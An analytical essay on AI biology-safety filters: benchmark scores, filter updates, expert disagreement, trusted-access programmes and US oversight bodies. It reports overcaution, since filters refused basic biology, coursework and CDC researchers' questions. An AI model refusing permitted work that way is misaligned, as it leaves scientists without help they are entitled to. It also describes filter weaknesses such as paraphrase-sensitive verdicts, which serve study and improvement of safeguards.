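| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

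The models kept their names, so the companies had presumably changed the safeguards around them. There is good evidence of this for Gemini. None of its refusals came from a provider-side filter in May, but nearly all did by July. SecureBio concludes from the scores that developers modify their safeguards over time, and it now runs a public tracker.

All four models answered nearly the same share of harmless prompts in July as in May. Gemini's result is encouraging because Google's new filter caught many more hazardous prompts while blocking few additional harmless ones on this test. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught fewer hazardous prompts than before, which is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have loosened its filter to help researchers, but the benefit would barely have shown up on BioTIER because GPT-5.5 was already answering almost all of the harmless prompts. The change could also have been accidental.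 Either way, a customer or regulator who relied on the May figures would have been wrong by July.

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filter even more in August. It reports that after the update, biology questions sent users to a weaker model about 85% less often. It says the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no figure for missed hazards, so nobody outside the company can calculate J for either version. If the invented filter above had cut its 10,094 blocks by 85%, the remaining 1,514 could include all 95 of the hazardous requests it used to catch, or none of them.

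None of the three papers tested Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Fable is also awkward for outsiders to test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate it because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Those responses are useful data for a test of refusals. But Anthropic also keeps users' prompts for 30 days, so some evaluators held back their private questions. A team with a secret set of hazardous prompts might well do the same.

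The best available figures for GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI's own scores on severe and harmless biology prompts. If those scores are simple rates, the model's J is about 0.98. But the scores measure only the model's trained refusals, and most of the refusals that Wintermute and colleagues counted came from provider-side filters.

### Complaints from scientists

Users noticed the strictest filter at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the next day The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions have also blocked researchers at the CDC. These researchers work to protect the public from disease, and a company could easily confirm their identities.

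Anthropic tells biologists in general that it knew the launch would be "frustrating for legitimate biology users" but considered the risk of misuse too great. To show that dangerous users exist, it cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment and says that several governments probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. The existence of such programs is a stronger reason to block expert help than to block a question about a blood test, and the August update broadly follows that distinction.

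The update changed little for virologists and toxicologists, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic has promised special access for vetted researchers like them.

Complaints are poor evidence of how often a filter goes wrong. People who get a good answer rarely write about it, and nobody counts the scientists who switch to another model. But complaints can show what harm a block does, which none of the three tests measures. A benchmark counts a refusal to explain a school biology topic and a refusal to help during an outbreak as one error each.

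## Can a filter apply a category that experts dispute?

Each team that tested the filters had to decide for itself which refusals were mistakes. A sceptic could go further and argue that nobody can build a correct filter for dangerous biology, however good the engineering:

1. A filter's category comes from rules or labels that people wrote.
2. Qualified people disagree about many cases.
3. Where they disagree, no agreed right answer exists.
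4. So no filter can be correct about those cases.

It is hard to deny that people define the category, but the rest of the argument is less secure. A bank can train a fraud filter on payments that later turned out to be fraudulent, and those outcomes correct the staff's guesses. Biological attacks are far too rare for that, so developers have to rely on human judgment. Even a filter that used only an official list of organisms would depend on the people who wrote the list.

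### How large the disputed edge is

Experts may disagree only about borderline cases and agree on a core that nearly everyone would block. Marshall and colleagues got specialists to agree on 398 prompts that a public model should refuse, so some core exists. Some of the best evidence of disagreement comes from four student projects that Greene and colleagues say were probably neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous.

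A test set that includes only consensus prompts can't show how often experts disagree, because it leaves out the prompts they disagree about. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their classification involved "subjective judgment around risk thresholds" and describe the boundary as a gradient. To measure how often experts disagree, a developer would need several reviewers to independently label each request in a random sample of real requests.

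Research on offensive online comments shows that giving each comment a single agreed label can hide much of the disagreement among the people who labeled it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a classifier that scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The same classifier's score fell to 0.73 after researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. People may well disagree more about insults than about virology, so the drop for a biology filter could be smaller. A developer could find out by keeping every reviewer's label instead of only the final verdict.

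### Which disagreements could shrink

Experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Two doctors may argue about a shadow on a scan until a biopsy settles it. Some disputes about dangerous research are like this, because they are about what an experiment will produce or how hard a technique is to copy.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies three other reasons that people disagree when they label AI outputs as safe or unsafe. Some labelers misunderstand the task and need better training. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, and its writers should clarify it. And some labelers hold different values, which calls for deliberation about whose views to include. Taking a majority vote doesn't distinguish between these causes.

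The remedies overlap in practice because, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying a policy often means making a value judgment. If the US government put a number on "substantial risk", for example, it would remove an ambiguity by deciding how much risk to accept. Similarly, Greene and colleagues thought a sentence in the instructions could settle whether illegal drugs count as a dual-use problem, but someone has to decide whether to count them.

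*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to separate differences of opinion from plain mistakes. In its model, the label that reviewer *i* believes to be correct for item *j* is

*μ*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ,

where *μ*ⱼ is a value common to all reviewers and *δ*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's own departure from it. Errors in recording that belief come on top. Suppose the common value for a request is 3 on a five-point scale of danger. A strict reviewer with a *δ* of 1 believes the answer is 4, but might write 5 at the end of a long day. If the developer asked again a month later, the slip would probably disappear and the strictness would remain.

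A stable difference between reviewers could still come from either facts or values. One way to tell would be to give the reviewers a missing fact, such as how often a technique fails, and see who changes their verdict. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each labeler's private rules from the labels. Their software marks which of 483 concepts, such as a weapon or a drug, appear in a text, and fits a simple model to each labeler's verdicts. These models predicted the verdicts of AI labelers with more than 80% accuracy. A similar tool might show that one biosecurity reviewer blocks anything about toxins while another blocks only practical instructions. It would need many labels from each reviewer, and experts have little time to provide them.

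### A filter's narrower question

A committee decides whether somebody should fund or perform research, while a filter decides whether one user should get one answer. Two virologists who disagree about funding a bird flu experiment could agree that an anonymous user shouldn't get detailed laboratory help with it, and that a student should get an explanation of the controversy. A refusal also doesn't stop the research, since the scientist can ask a colleague or read the literature.

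The right answer can depend on who can use the model. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a consumer assistant open to everyone should not have to meet the same standard as a restricted platform for verified life scientists. Reviewers who can't agree on a request in the abstract might easily agree once they know which service received it.

But the narrower question is not always easier, because a reviewer has to estimate how much the reply would add to what the user could find elsewhere, including from less restrictive models. The reviewer also knows less about the user than a committee knows about an applicant. Experts who agreed on all of that could still disagree about how much to inconvenience scientists for a small reduction in risk.

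The sceptic's conclusion also depends on what "correct" means. Drivers may argue about whether a speed limit should be 50 or 60, but a camera can correctly apply whichever limit the authorities set. A filter can likewise correctly apply a disputed rule if the rule is clear enough, even if it is the wrong rule.

### Consistency, validity and legitimacy

People who call a filter "good" may mean any of three things. A filter is consistent if it treats like cases alike, valid if its category matches real danger, and legitimate if someone entitled to decide defined the category. A filter can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a program that blocked every mention of "gain of function" would be consistent, but it would mostly block cancer research.

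Consistency is the main strength of a classifier, which doesn't get tired as people do. In a study of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy breast scans they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites this result as a reason to track how experts' reliability changes.

A filter can, however, react to irrelevant differences in wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open-source "guard models", which check whether another model's replies are safe. One gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." Depending on the model, 24% to 83% of replies with middling scores had at least one paraphrase that changed the verdict. For replies rated safe with high confidence, the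 figure was below 1%. Additional training cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%. The test used small models and text related to hate speech, so it doesn't show how often a biology filter has this fault, but it suggests that developers should check for it and can reduce it.

A filter can also be consistent but arbitrary. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained classifiers for offensive text several times, changing only the random numbers used to start the process. The versions were about equally accurate overall, but the classification of roughly 30% of the texts could change from one version to another. Classifications sometimes differed even for texts on which the human labelers had been unanimous. A company that releases one version will treat identical requests from all users alike, but a version trained with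 different random numbers would have blocked different requests.

Deciding which cases are alike requires judgment. A filter that checks only the wording of requests will treat a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker the same way if they type the same thing, although anyone who knew both people would call the cases different.

Validity is harder to get from a machine because the labels it learns from may be wrong, and there are few real attacks to check them against. Machines can still help with factual questions. A model that analyzes an attached file might recognize a toxin that a hurried human reviewer would miss. Trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory can also show which kinds of help matter. Wintermute and colleagues write, "Better detection, however, does not settle what to refuse." They regard the acceptable level of risk as a matter of human values and governance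 norms.

No machine can make a rule legitimate, because legitimacy depends on who chose the rule and by what right. At present a rule can gain authority simply because it is convenient to use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6% of the BioTIER prompts that a public model should refuse, which ranked it second among 13 models. By reporting this score, the developer adopted, at least for measurement, a rule set by specialists at a nonprofit. Nobody gave those specialists authority over what the public may ask, although they are well qualified and a public standard is better than a secret one.

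### Agreeing with reviewers 72% of the time

Developers often judge a filter by how closely it matches human reviewers. On disputed requests, this measure has a ceiling. Imagine 100 requests and a large pool of reviewers. On 60 of the requests, the reviewers split 6 to 4 over whether to block. On the other 40, they split 9 to 1. A filter that always follows the majority will agree with a randomly chosen reviewer

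(0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 90%) = 72%

of the time. No filter can do better on this measure, because any other answer would match fewer reviewers. A developer who saw the 72% and ordered engineers to fix the remaining 28% would be asking for the impossible.

The filter also agrees with a randomly chosen reviewer more often than a second reviewer would, which is only 64% of the time. This is because the filter always gives the larger group's answer, while a reviewer is sometimes in the smaller group, so it doesn't mean the filter has better judgment.

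The measure also shows little about how a filter handles the closely split requests. The table compares three filters that all follow the majority on the 40 easier ones.

| What the filter does with the 60 closely split requests | Agreement with a random reviewer on all 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows the majority | 72% |
| Tosses a coin | 66% |
| Follows the minority | 60% |

A filter that decided most of the requests by coin toss would score 66%, only six points below the best possible filter. Someone who saw that score might reasonably assume that the filter was slightly worse than the best one.

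Following the majority is not always wise either. The four reviewers in the minority might be the only ones who know the organism in question. A majority vote also treats a missed hazard and an over-refusal as equally bad. If a missed hazard could be a thousand times worse, a developer might want to block a request that only one reviewer in ten considers dangerous, at least until someone has asked that reviewer why.

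### Learning from reviewers who disagree

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people are genuinely uncertain, a model should treat the spread of their labels as the truth, instead of learning a single label. If 60% of experts considered a request hazardous, a classifier trained this way would give it a score of 60% rather than simply calling it hazardous.

The training is not especially difficult. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large comparison in which two simple methods beat more complex ones. One trains the model on the percentages, and the other treats each person's label as a separate example. But the paper also notes that matching the spread of human labels is different from making good decisions. A filter that correctly predicts a 60–40 split still has to block the request or answer it. The percentage also doesn't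 show whether six out of ten reviewers are certain of the danger or all ten are slightly worried.

Gordon and colleagues developed a method, jury learning, that considers who disagrees as well as how many. It predicts how each labeler would judge a new item. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as how many women it includes, and the system combines the jurors' predicted votes. When 18 moderators of online communities each designed a jury to judge offensive comments, their juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision.

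A biosecurity version might have seats for virologists, doctors, security analysts and members of the public. If replacing one virologist with a security analyst reversed the verdict on a whole class of requests, the developer would know that the choice of jury mattered for those requests. Making that choice visible helps with legitimacy, but someone would still have to decide who gets the seats. The simulated jurors also can't question a user or persuade each other. The method also needs many labels from many people, and even the Greene study had only 18 experts.

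### Handing cases to a person

Another option is for the filter to pass difficult cases to a human expert. In "learning to defer", which Mou and colleagues study, a classifier works alongside a second component that chooses between the classifier and the expert. The standard rule is to defer when

P(the expert is right) ≥ P(the classifier's best answer is right).

If a radiologist reads a certain kind of scan correctly 85% of the time and the classifier is correct 70% of the time, the system sends the scan to the radiologist. Mou and colleagues' system also tracks the expert's recent record, so that it defers less to someone who is getting tired. It did better than standard versions in tests with simulated experts.

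The rule assumes that every case has a true label, and it gives odd results when a case has none. Suppose a developer treats the majority's view as the truth for requests that split reviewers 6 to 4. A randomly chosen reviewer would match the majority 60% of the time, while a classifier that has learned to predict the majority would match it almost every time. The system would therefore decide the disputed requests itself instead of sending them to a reviewer. The same would happen if the developer used a randomly chosen reviewer's verdict as the truth, because the classifier would match that verdict 60% of the time and a second reviewer would match it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

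So accuracy alone is a poor reason to send disputed requests to people. A better reason is that a person can gather more information, such as whether the user works at a real laboratory. The person may also have the authority to make value judgments, which the classifier lacks. The developer could have the system defer to a person whenever it predicts a close split. In the example, it would defer on 60 of the 100 requests, so the developer would need either many reviewers or a narrower definition of "close".

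Tracking reviewers' reliability would be difficult too. Mou and colleagues' system learns from cases in which someone later checks the expert's answer. Hospitals can often check, but a biosecurity reviewer who lets a request through may never learn whether it was dangerous.

### One uniform error or many scattered ones

A widely used filter makes the same mistake for everyone, whereas separate committees make different mistakes. If 200 committees each considered a similar project that they ought to reject, and each had an independent 5% chance of approving it, ten would approve it on average. If all 200 instead followed a single rule with a 5% chance of being wrong, the average would still be ten, but there would be a 95% chance that none would approve it and a 5% chance that all 200 would. For a risk that could be catastrophic, many people would reasonably fear the single rule more.

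"Algorithmic monoculture" is the use of one algorithm for every decision. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find it less harmful than critics suppose. Critics usually complain that a job applicant rejected by one employer's software will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do.

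That answer doesn't carry over to AI filters, because the number of requests they can approve isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every employer hired anyone above a set score, variety among the algorithms would get more people hired. Filters work the same way, so variety among them helps both legitimate and malicious users. Suppose five companies run filters that each wrongly block 10% of legitimate requests and miss 10% of hazardous ones. If the filters err independently, a scientist who tries all five will almost never be blocked by every one, but an attacker who does the same has about a 41% chance of getting an answer. If the filters are identical, the scientist has a 10% chance of being blocked by all five, and the attacker has a 10% chance of getting an answer.

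Marshall and colleagues favor a shared minimum standard because a strict filter offers little protection if an equally capable model has a lax one. They also warn that uniform rules can create "shared blind spots". Their results show that such a blind spot can exist even without uniform rules. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one hazardous subject, which the team does not name. For each of the four strictest models, that subject accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts the model answered.

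Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Several independent judges can together know more than one judge who is better than each of them. Using different filters also lets people see what happens under different standards. If every filter blocked a certain kind of virology question, nobody would learn whether answering it was safe. A company could recover some of the lost information by combining several differently trained classifiers into one filter, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure how practical this is.

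A large advantage of a uniform error is that people can find it and fix it everywhere at once. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, users didn't have to wait for hundreds of committees to change their habits. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change "a careful bet". A committee's mistake may stay in its own files for years. But outsiders can find a filter's errors only if they can test it, and a mistaken update also reaches everyone at once.

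Whether AI filters should share a common standard seems to depend on the request. A common standard is better for clear steps towards a weapon, because a single lax filter can allow what the others block. When experts disagree about a request, however, a common standard could deny legitimate scientists help everywhere because of a judgment that many of their peers reject, so some variety among filters is probably worth the risk.

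### Who has to prove the case

Someone still has to set a default for the disputed requests. The best argument for broad caution is that a scientist who meets a refusal can usually wait, ask a colleague or apply for special access, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Anthropic adds that some material obstacles to an attack are shrinking, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and laboratory kits more standardized. On this view, if a sizable minority of informed people think an answer could contribute to a catastrophe, a company shouldn't release it just because the majority is less worried.

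This argument is weaker if the refusals also cause deaths. If they delay a vaccine by a year, people can die waiting for it. Those deaths are as irreversible as deaths from an attack, although much harder to trace to a filter. A cautious developer has to take them into account, and should be able to say what evidence would justify relaxing the rule.

Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist from June 2026, argues for permissiveness. The biologist says all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants strong regulation must show that a particular technology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit, not just imagine a catastrophe. The post cites cryptography, which the US government once restricted as a munition. The biologist also complains that Fable 5's launch filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate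 coursework.

The biologist's best point is that Anthropic justifies its restrictions partly with tests that outsiders can't inspect, so they can't tell whether the tests measure danger. The biologist looked at BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic lets people examine, and reported several errors, including a question about a human organ based on what appeared to be mouse genes. The check was brief, and the biologist concedes that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. Errors in a test of ordinary biology are also only weak evidence about the company's security tests. Still, a company that restricts a whole field should expect people to ask for proof, and it could show the tests to independent experts without publishing them.

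The post is less convincing about how much AI can do. The biologist argues that intelligence alone can't produce sudden leaps in biology, because researchers must still run slow experiments, so society will have time to respond to new dangers. But the biologist also writes that advanced models could save millions of lives. If AI can speed up medicine that much despite the slow experiments, it might speed up some harmful work too, and an attacker doesn't need to run clinical trials. The biologist bases part of the argument on essays by Mechanize, which sponsored the post and builds training tasks for AI companies.

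The dispute that remains after the August update is mostly about virology, toxicology and molecular design. In these fields, the cautious side wants proof that an answer is safe, while the permissive side wants proof that it is dangerous, and for many requests nobody has either kind of proof.

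## Who decides when a filter cannot

For many requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, nobody can show whether an answer is safe or dangerous, but the filter still has to allow or block the request. A backstop is a person, body or later check that takes over such decisions or catches the filter's mistakes. The existing backstops belong to AI companies, to the federal government as a funder of research, and to firms that sell synthetic DNA. They cover different things, and a request that one of them handles badly doesn't automatically pass to another.

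### Access for vetted scientists

A filter usually has no information about who is asking. Under managed access, the company checks the user in advance and then loosens the filter for that user. The company judges an organization and its purpose once, much as a committee considers a project, instead of guessing about a stranger with every question.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form and contract for organizations that want to use the company's main models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. They may use the models only for the activities in their approved application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The contract also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must tell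 OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline the federal policy gives scientists for reporting an unexpected DGOF result.

According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI runs a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for the life sciences. A member of OpenAI's team reviews each application, and its *Request access* page describes the release as limited.

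Anthropic's program is newer. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biologists to its Opus models, which are weaker than Fable. By September, the first participants had joined its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. They could use Mythos 5.1, then available only to US organizations, with safeguards designed for professional research. Life scientists can now apply for that model's successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

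The US government has some say in who gets these models. Anthropic developed the program with the government, and restored an earlier model, Mythos 5, to a set of US organizations only after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval. It is unclear whether officials take part in decisions about individual biologists.

Scientists outside large institutions complain that these programs shut them out. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one researcher worries about colleagues in Brazil and other countries where equipment and software are already scarce. A virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account and no budget for one, so its researchers pay for personal accounts. A PhD student in the United States has a similar problem, although the student's department pays for the account.

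These posts are anonymous, and the people who wrote them were annoyed, but OpenAI's terms support their main point because only an organization can apply. Under the contract, the customer must also cover certain costs if someone misuses its access and harms a third party, a risk that a small laboratory may not be able to take. NTI lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, none of which is small, as early partners for GPT-Rosalind.

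OpenAI has a good reason to prefer organizations. An employer can investigate its staff, restrict their laboratory access and dismiss them, while an individual can offer little more than a promise. The PhD student suggests vetting individuals every year instead, using a background check, proof that they work in biology, an automatic search for their publications and a questionnaire. This would help many of the people who can't apply now. But the student concedes that background checks are easiest for US citizens, and a publication search would favor established scientists over beginners.

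A compromise would be to let a university vouch for a researcher without buying a company-wide account. Anthropic already verifies scientists in roughly this way to give them free or discounted subscriptions. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution verifies their position and can then add the rest of the lab. The discount doesn't loosen the biology filter, and a mistake about a discount does much less harm than a mistake about access, but the arrangement shows that a company can check scientists one laboratory at a time. Anthropic also says that projects likely to trigger the filter "may be eligible for exemptions" in its grant program for research on rare diseases.

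Even under managed access, restricted models can reach people whom nobody approved. NTI cites reports of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, within days of its announcement. Approved users can also lose access unfairly. OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund at its "sole discretion", and the contract describes no appeal process. A laboratory that planned a year's work around the model would depend on the company's goodwill.

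### Who judged the banned researchers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company's staff judged biologists they suspected of dangerous work. It describes five cases from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons.

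| Research | What the filter did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| Studying how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Allowed Claude to draft a full grant application in about an hour |
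| Cataloging venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs | Allowed most of the work |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Allowed most of the work |

Anthropic's own investigators judged these cases, and they had more information than a filter does. In the chikungunya case, they noticed that the application seemed to come from civilian scientists but that the work would take place at a military research institute. The bird flu researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and labels in the data suggested that the group had the virus in its laboratory. The researcher redesigning toxins had told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

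None of this evidence shows for certain what the researchers intended. Military institutes, including some in the United States, also develop vaccines. Scientists sometimes keep a report vague to protect an unpublished discovery. NIH paid for both studies that made bird flu spread between ferrets in 2011, and nobody accused Fouchier or Kawaoka of building a weapon. The smallpox-related project was designed to show that removing a viral gene weakens the virus. That knowledge is useful for making vaccines, but it could also help somebody strengthen a virus.

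Anthropic acknowledged this, writing of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A reader who saw only that headline might think the company was more certain than it was.

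Anthropic could ban the researchers without deciding what they intended. In the two toxin cases, the reason it gives for the bans is use from an unsupported region. Like other list-based rules, the regional restriction is easy to apply, even for a reviewer who knows nothing about toxins. But it settled these cases only because of where the researchers were. If a scientist in Ohio had asked for help with the same catalog of venoms, the company would have had to judge the research itself.

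Anthropic argues that even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a fair warning about relying on a user's stated purpose, but it also makes suspicion very hard to disprove, because a scientist who honestly says a project is for painkillers gives the same kind of explanation an unwitting weapons researcher would.

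So it matters who hears a banned user's side. Anthropic's report doesn't describe any appeal for the people the company banned. Its identity checks do allow appeals, but *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic's own staff may consult the verification records to review them, so the company reviews its own decisions. A wrong decision could harm a scientist beyond the loss of an account, because Anthropic shared its findings in the chikungunya case with government authorities and other AI companies. It withheld the scientists' names from the public because exposure could have harmed them.

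Mistakes seem quite possible in a larger effort of this kind. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An investigator who judged people by their institution alone would have suspected mostly harmless ones.

The bans also had a limited effect, as the operator of the service behind the chikungunya request was back within days. Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably identify intent in technical biology, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest capabilities is through programs for trusted users. Such programs would make it harder to use Claude anonymously. But Anthropic describes all the people in its five cases as working scientists, and some had credible institutions behind them. An identity check would have confirmed who they were, but not what their research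 was for.

### Who checks the rules

If a company applies a bad rule correctly, an appeal won't help, because the reviewer will apply the same rule, so somebody has to be able to question the rule.

Outside testing is the best-developed check of this kind. Groups such as SecureBio don't need a company's permission to measure what its filter blocks, and they can repeat the test when the filter changes. However, testers choose their own definition of a hazard, so they can show that a company is stricter than they would be, but not that it is wrong. They also can't tell whether a refusal was deliberate unless the company publishes its rules.

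Anthropic and OpenAI both consult outside experts, but a company that chooses its advisers can avoid experts likely to challenge it. It also doesn't have to follow the advice it receives or disclose it.

A standing panel with publicly named members would be a stronger check. Its members could read the secret rules under a confidentiality agreement, as the federal policy suggests for the university committees that review sensitive projects. They could then say publicly whether they thought the rules were too broad, without revealing them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have set up such a panel for its biology filter.

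A record of contested decisions would also help. For each kind of disputed request, it could give the rule that applied, how the reviewers split, what they decided, and how often the company reversed itself. Most of this would be little use to an attacker, particularly if the company grouped the requests into broad subjects. Scientists could use it to see whether anyone had successfully appealed a refusal like theirs, and it would also be useful to other companies with the same problem.

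The government has not set a good example here. GAO found in January 2026 that HHS told other federal officials how many projects involved certain dangerous pathogens, what the risks were and how researchers had reduced them, but did not report this more widely. Some HHS officials told GAO they favored sharing general information with the public. A count of projects and a summary of the precautions would reveal few of the secrets that laboratories have good reason to keep.

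### The federal panel

The 2026 policy is meant to correct some of this by having a single federal panel review potential DGOF research. The government does not seem to have announced the panel yet, so its powers still exist only in the policy's text.

The U.S. Government requires the panel to publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Reviewers under the 2017 system were anonymous. Law enforcement, defense and intelligence agencies will be able to share information with the panel, which should help its scientists judge who might misuse the research. The panel must also report to the public each year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that would endanger security or reveal business secrets.

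The panel's most useful power may be to audit up to 25% of each year's negative declarations, in which scientists state that their work is not dangerous. Nobody outside the agencies could see such cases under the earlier system. Suppose a laboratory wrongly declares one project harmless every year. If the panel audits a random 25% of all declarations each year, it has a 68% chance of picking at least one of that laboratory's mistakes within four years. At 5%, the chance is about 19%.

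Random audits also let the panel estimate how many projects the first reviewers miss overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that scientists file 40,000 negative declarations in a year, and the panel audits 10,000 and finds three that should have gone to full review. The full 40,000 would then probably include about a dozen such projects. An estimate based on three cases is very rough, but nobody could make any such estimate for the earlier policies.

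Under the policy, the panel "may" carry out these audits, and 25% is a maximum, so auditing nothing would also comply. Reading 10,000 declarations properly would take a large staff. An auditor who disagrees with a scientist's declaration has not necessarily found a mistake, since experts often disagree about such projects. The panel could account for this disagreement by having two people audit the same declarations separately and publishing how often they agreed.

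The panel is also not fully independent. The agencies that fund research set it up, and government officials can sit on it. The panel gives the funding agency a "final recommendation", but the policy doesn't require the agency to follow it. In practice, an agency would find it hard to defend funding a project that the panel had called DGOF research, because the policy bans such funding. It could more easily ignore the panel's advice about safeguards.

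Funding agencies must report to the White House each year on the projects the panel reviewed, with any suggestions for improving the process. The White House may also compare a sample of studies to see whether different agencies apply the policy consistently. This would directly test Lipsitch's worry that some agencies will be too strict and others too permissive, although the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the result.

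The panel has no role in AI filters. It reviews proposals for federal money, not questions that a filter has blocked. Its annual reports could still be useful to AI companies, because they might contain the first regular public record of how a qualified body decided disputed cases. If the reports are detailed enough, a company could check whether its filter blocks help with research that the panel has cleared.

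### A group to watch AI, and a bill for a stronger board

The policy leaves AI to a group of officials from several agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene the group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including research done purely on computers. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology. But the policy gives it only the job of monitoring, with no deadline, no power to block anything and no duty to publish. Because the funding ban exempts purely computational work, the group is currently the policy's only provision for monitoring such work when no country or person of concern takes part.

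A monitoring group could still help with filters by collecting companies' rules in confidence, comparing them, and identifying subjects on which one company blocks what the others allow. It could also tell the companies about threats they can't see. But if it only monitors, the companies will still make the decisions.

Some members of Congress want a body with more power over research than the panel in the 2026 policy, which only makes recommendations. In March 2025, according to GAO, they introduced bills in the Senate and the House to create the Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent board that would have to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research. Because the board would be established by law, a later president couldn't abolish it as easily as President Trump set aside the 2024 policy. The bills do not appear to have passed.

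An independent board would address the complaint that funding agencies review research they fund themselves. It might also be slower and more cautious than those agencies. Like the panel, it would cover federally funded research, not questions to a chatbot.

Private laboratories are a gap in all of these arrangements. For years, GAO has recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from the country's high-containment laboratories, including private research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. By December 2025, the government had not acted on the recommendation.

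### Checks on the laboratory

Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still has to do the work, and other people may notice at that point. At American universities, an institutional biosafety committee reviews experiments with certain organisms before they start. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes a new basis for these committees, which would replace guidelines that are nearly 50 years old and deal mainly with genetic engineering.

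The draft covers laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves at least one of several hazards, including natural microbes that cause disease in people, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, and toxins. A university that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, whoever pays for it. NIH plans to match the level of oversight to the risk and wants to remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk work. It accepted comments until October 19, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication. The existing guidelines presumably apply until then.

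Unlike a filter, these committees can inspect the laboratory and question the scientist. But the draft policy is about laboratory safety, so it doesn't cover computer work or conversations with an AI model. It also doesn't apply to a private company without NIH funding or to someone working in a garage. NIH has asked how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions outside the policy and how to address biosecurity, which suggests that it sees both as weak points.

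DNA synthesis companies are another check. Many biologists order custom DNA from these firms, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. This screening is voluntary in the United States. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, would make it mandatory, NTI reports. In June, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to Nextgov. The request makes sense because screening works no matter which AI model the customer used, if any. Mandatory screening would also place part of the burden of preventing misuse on an industry other than AI.

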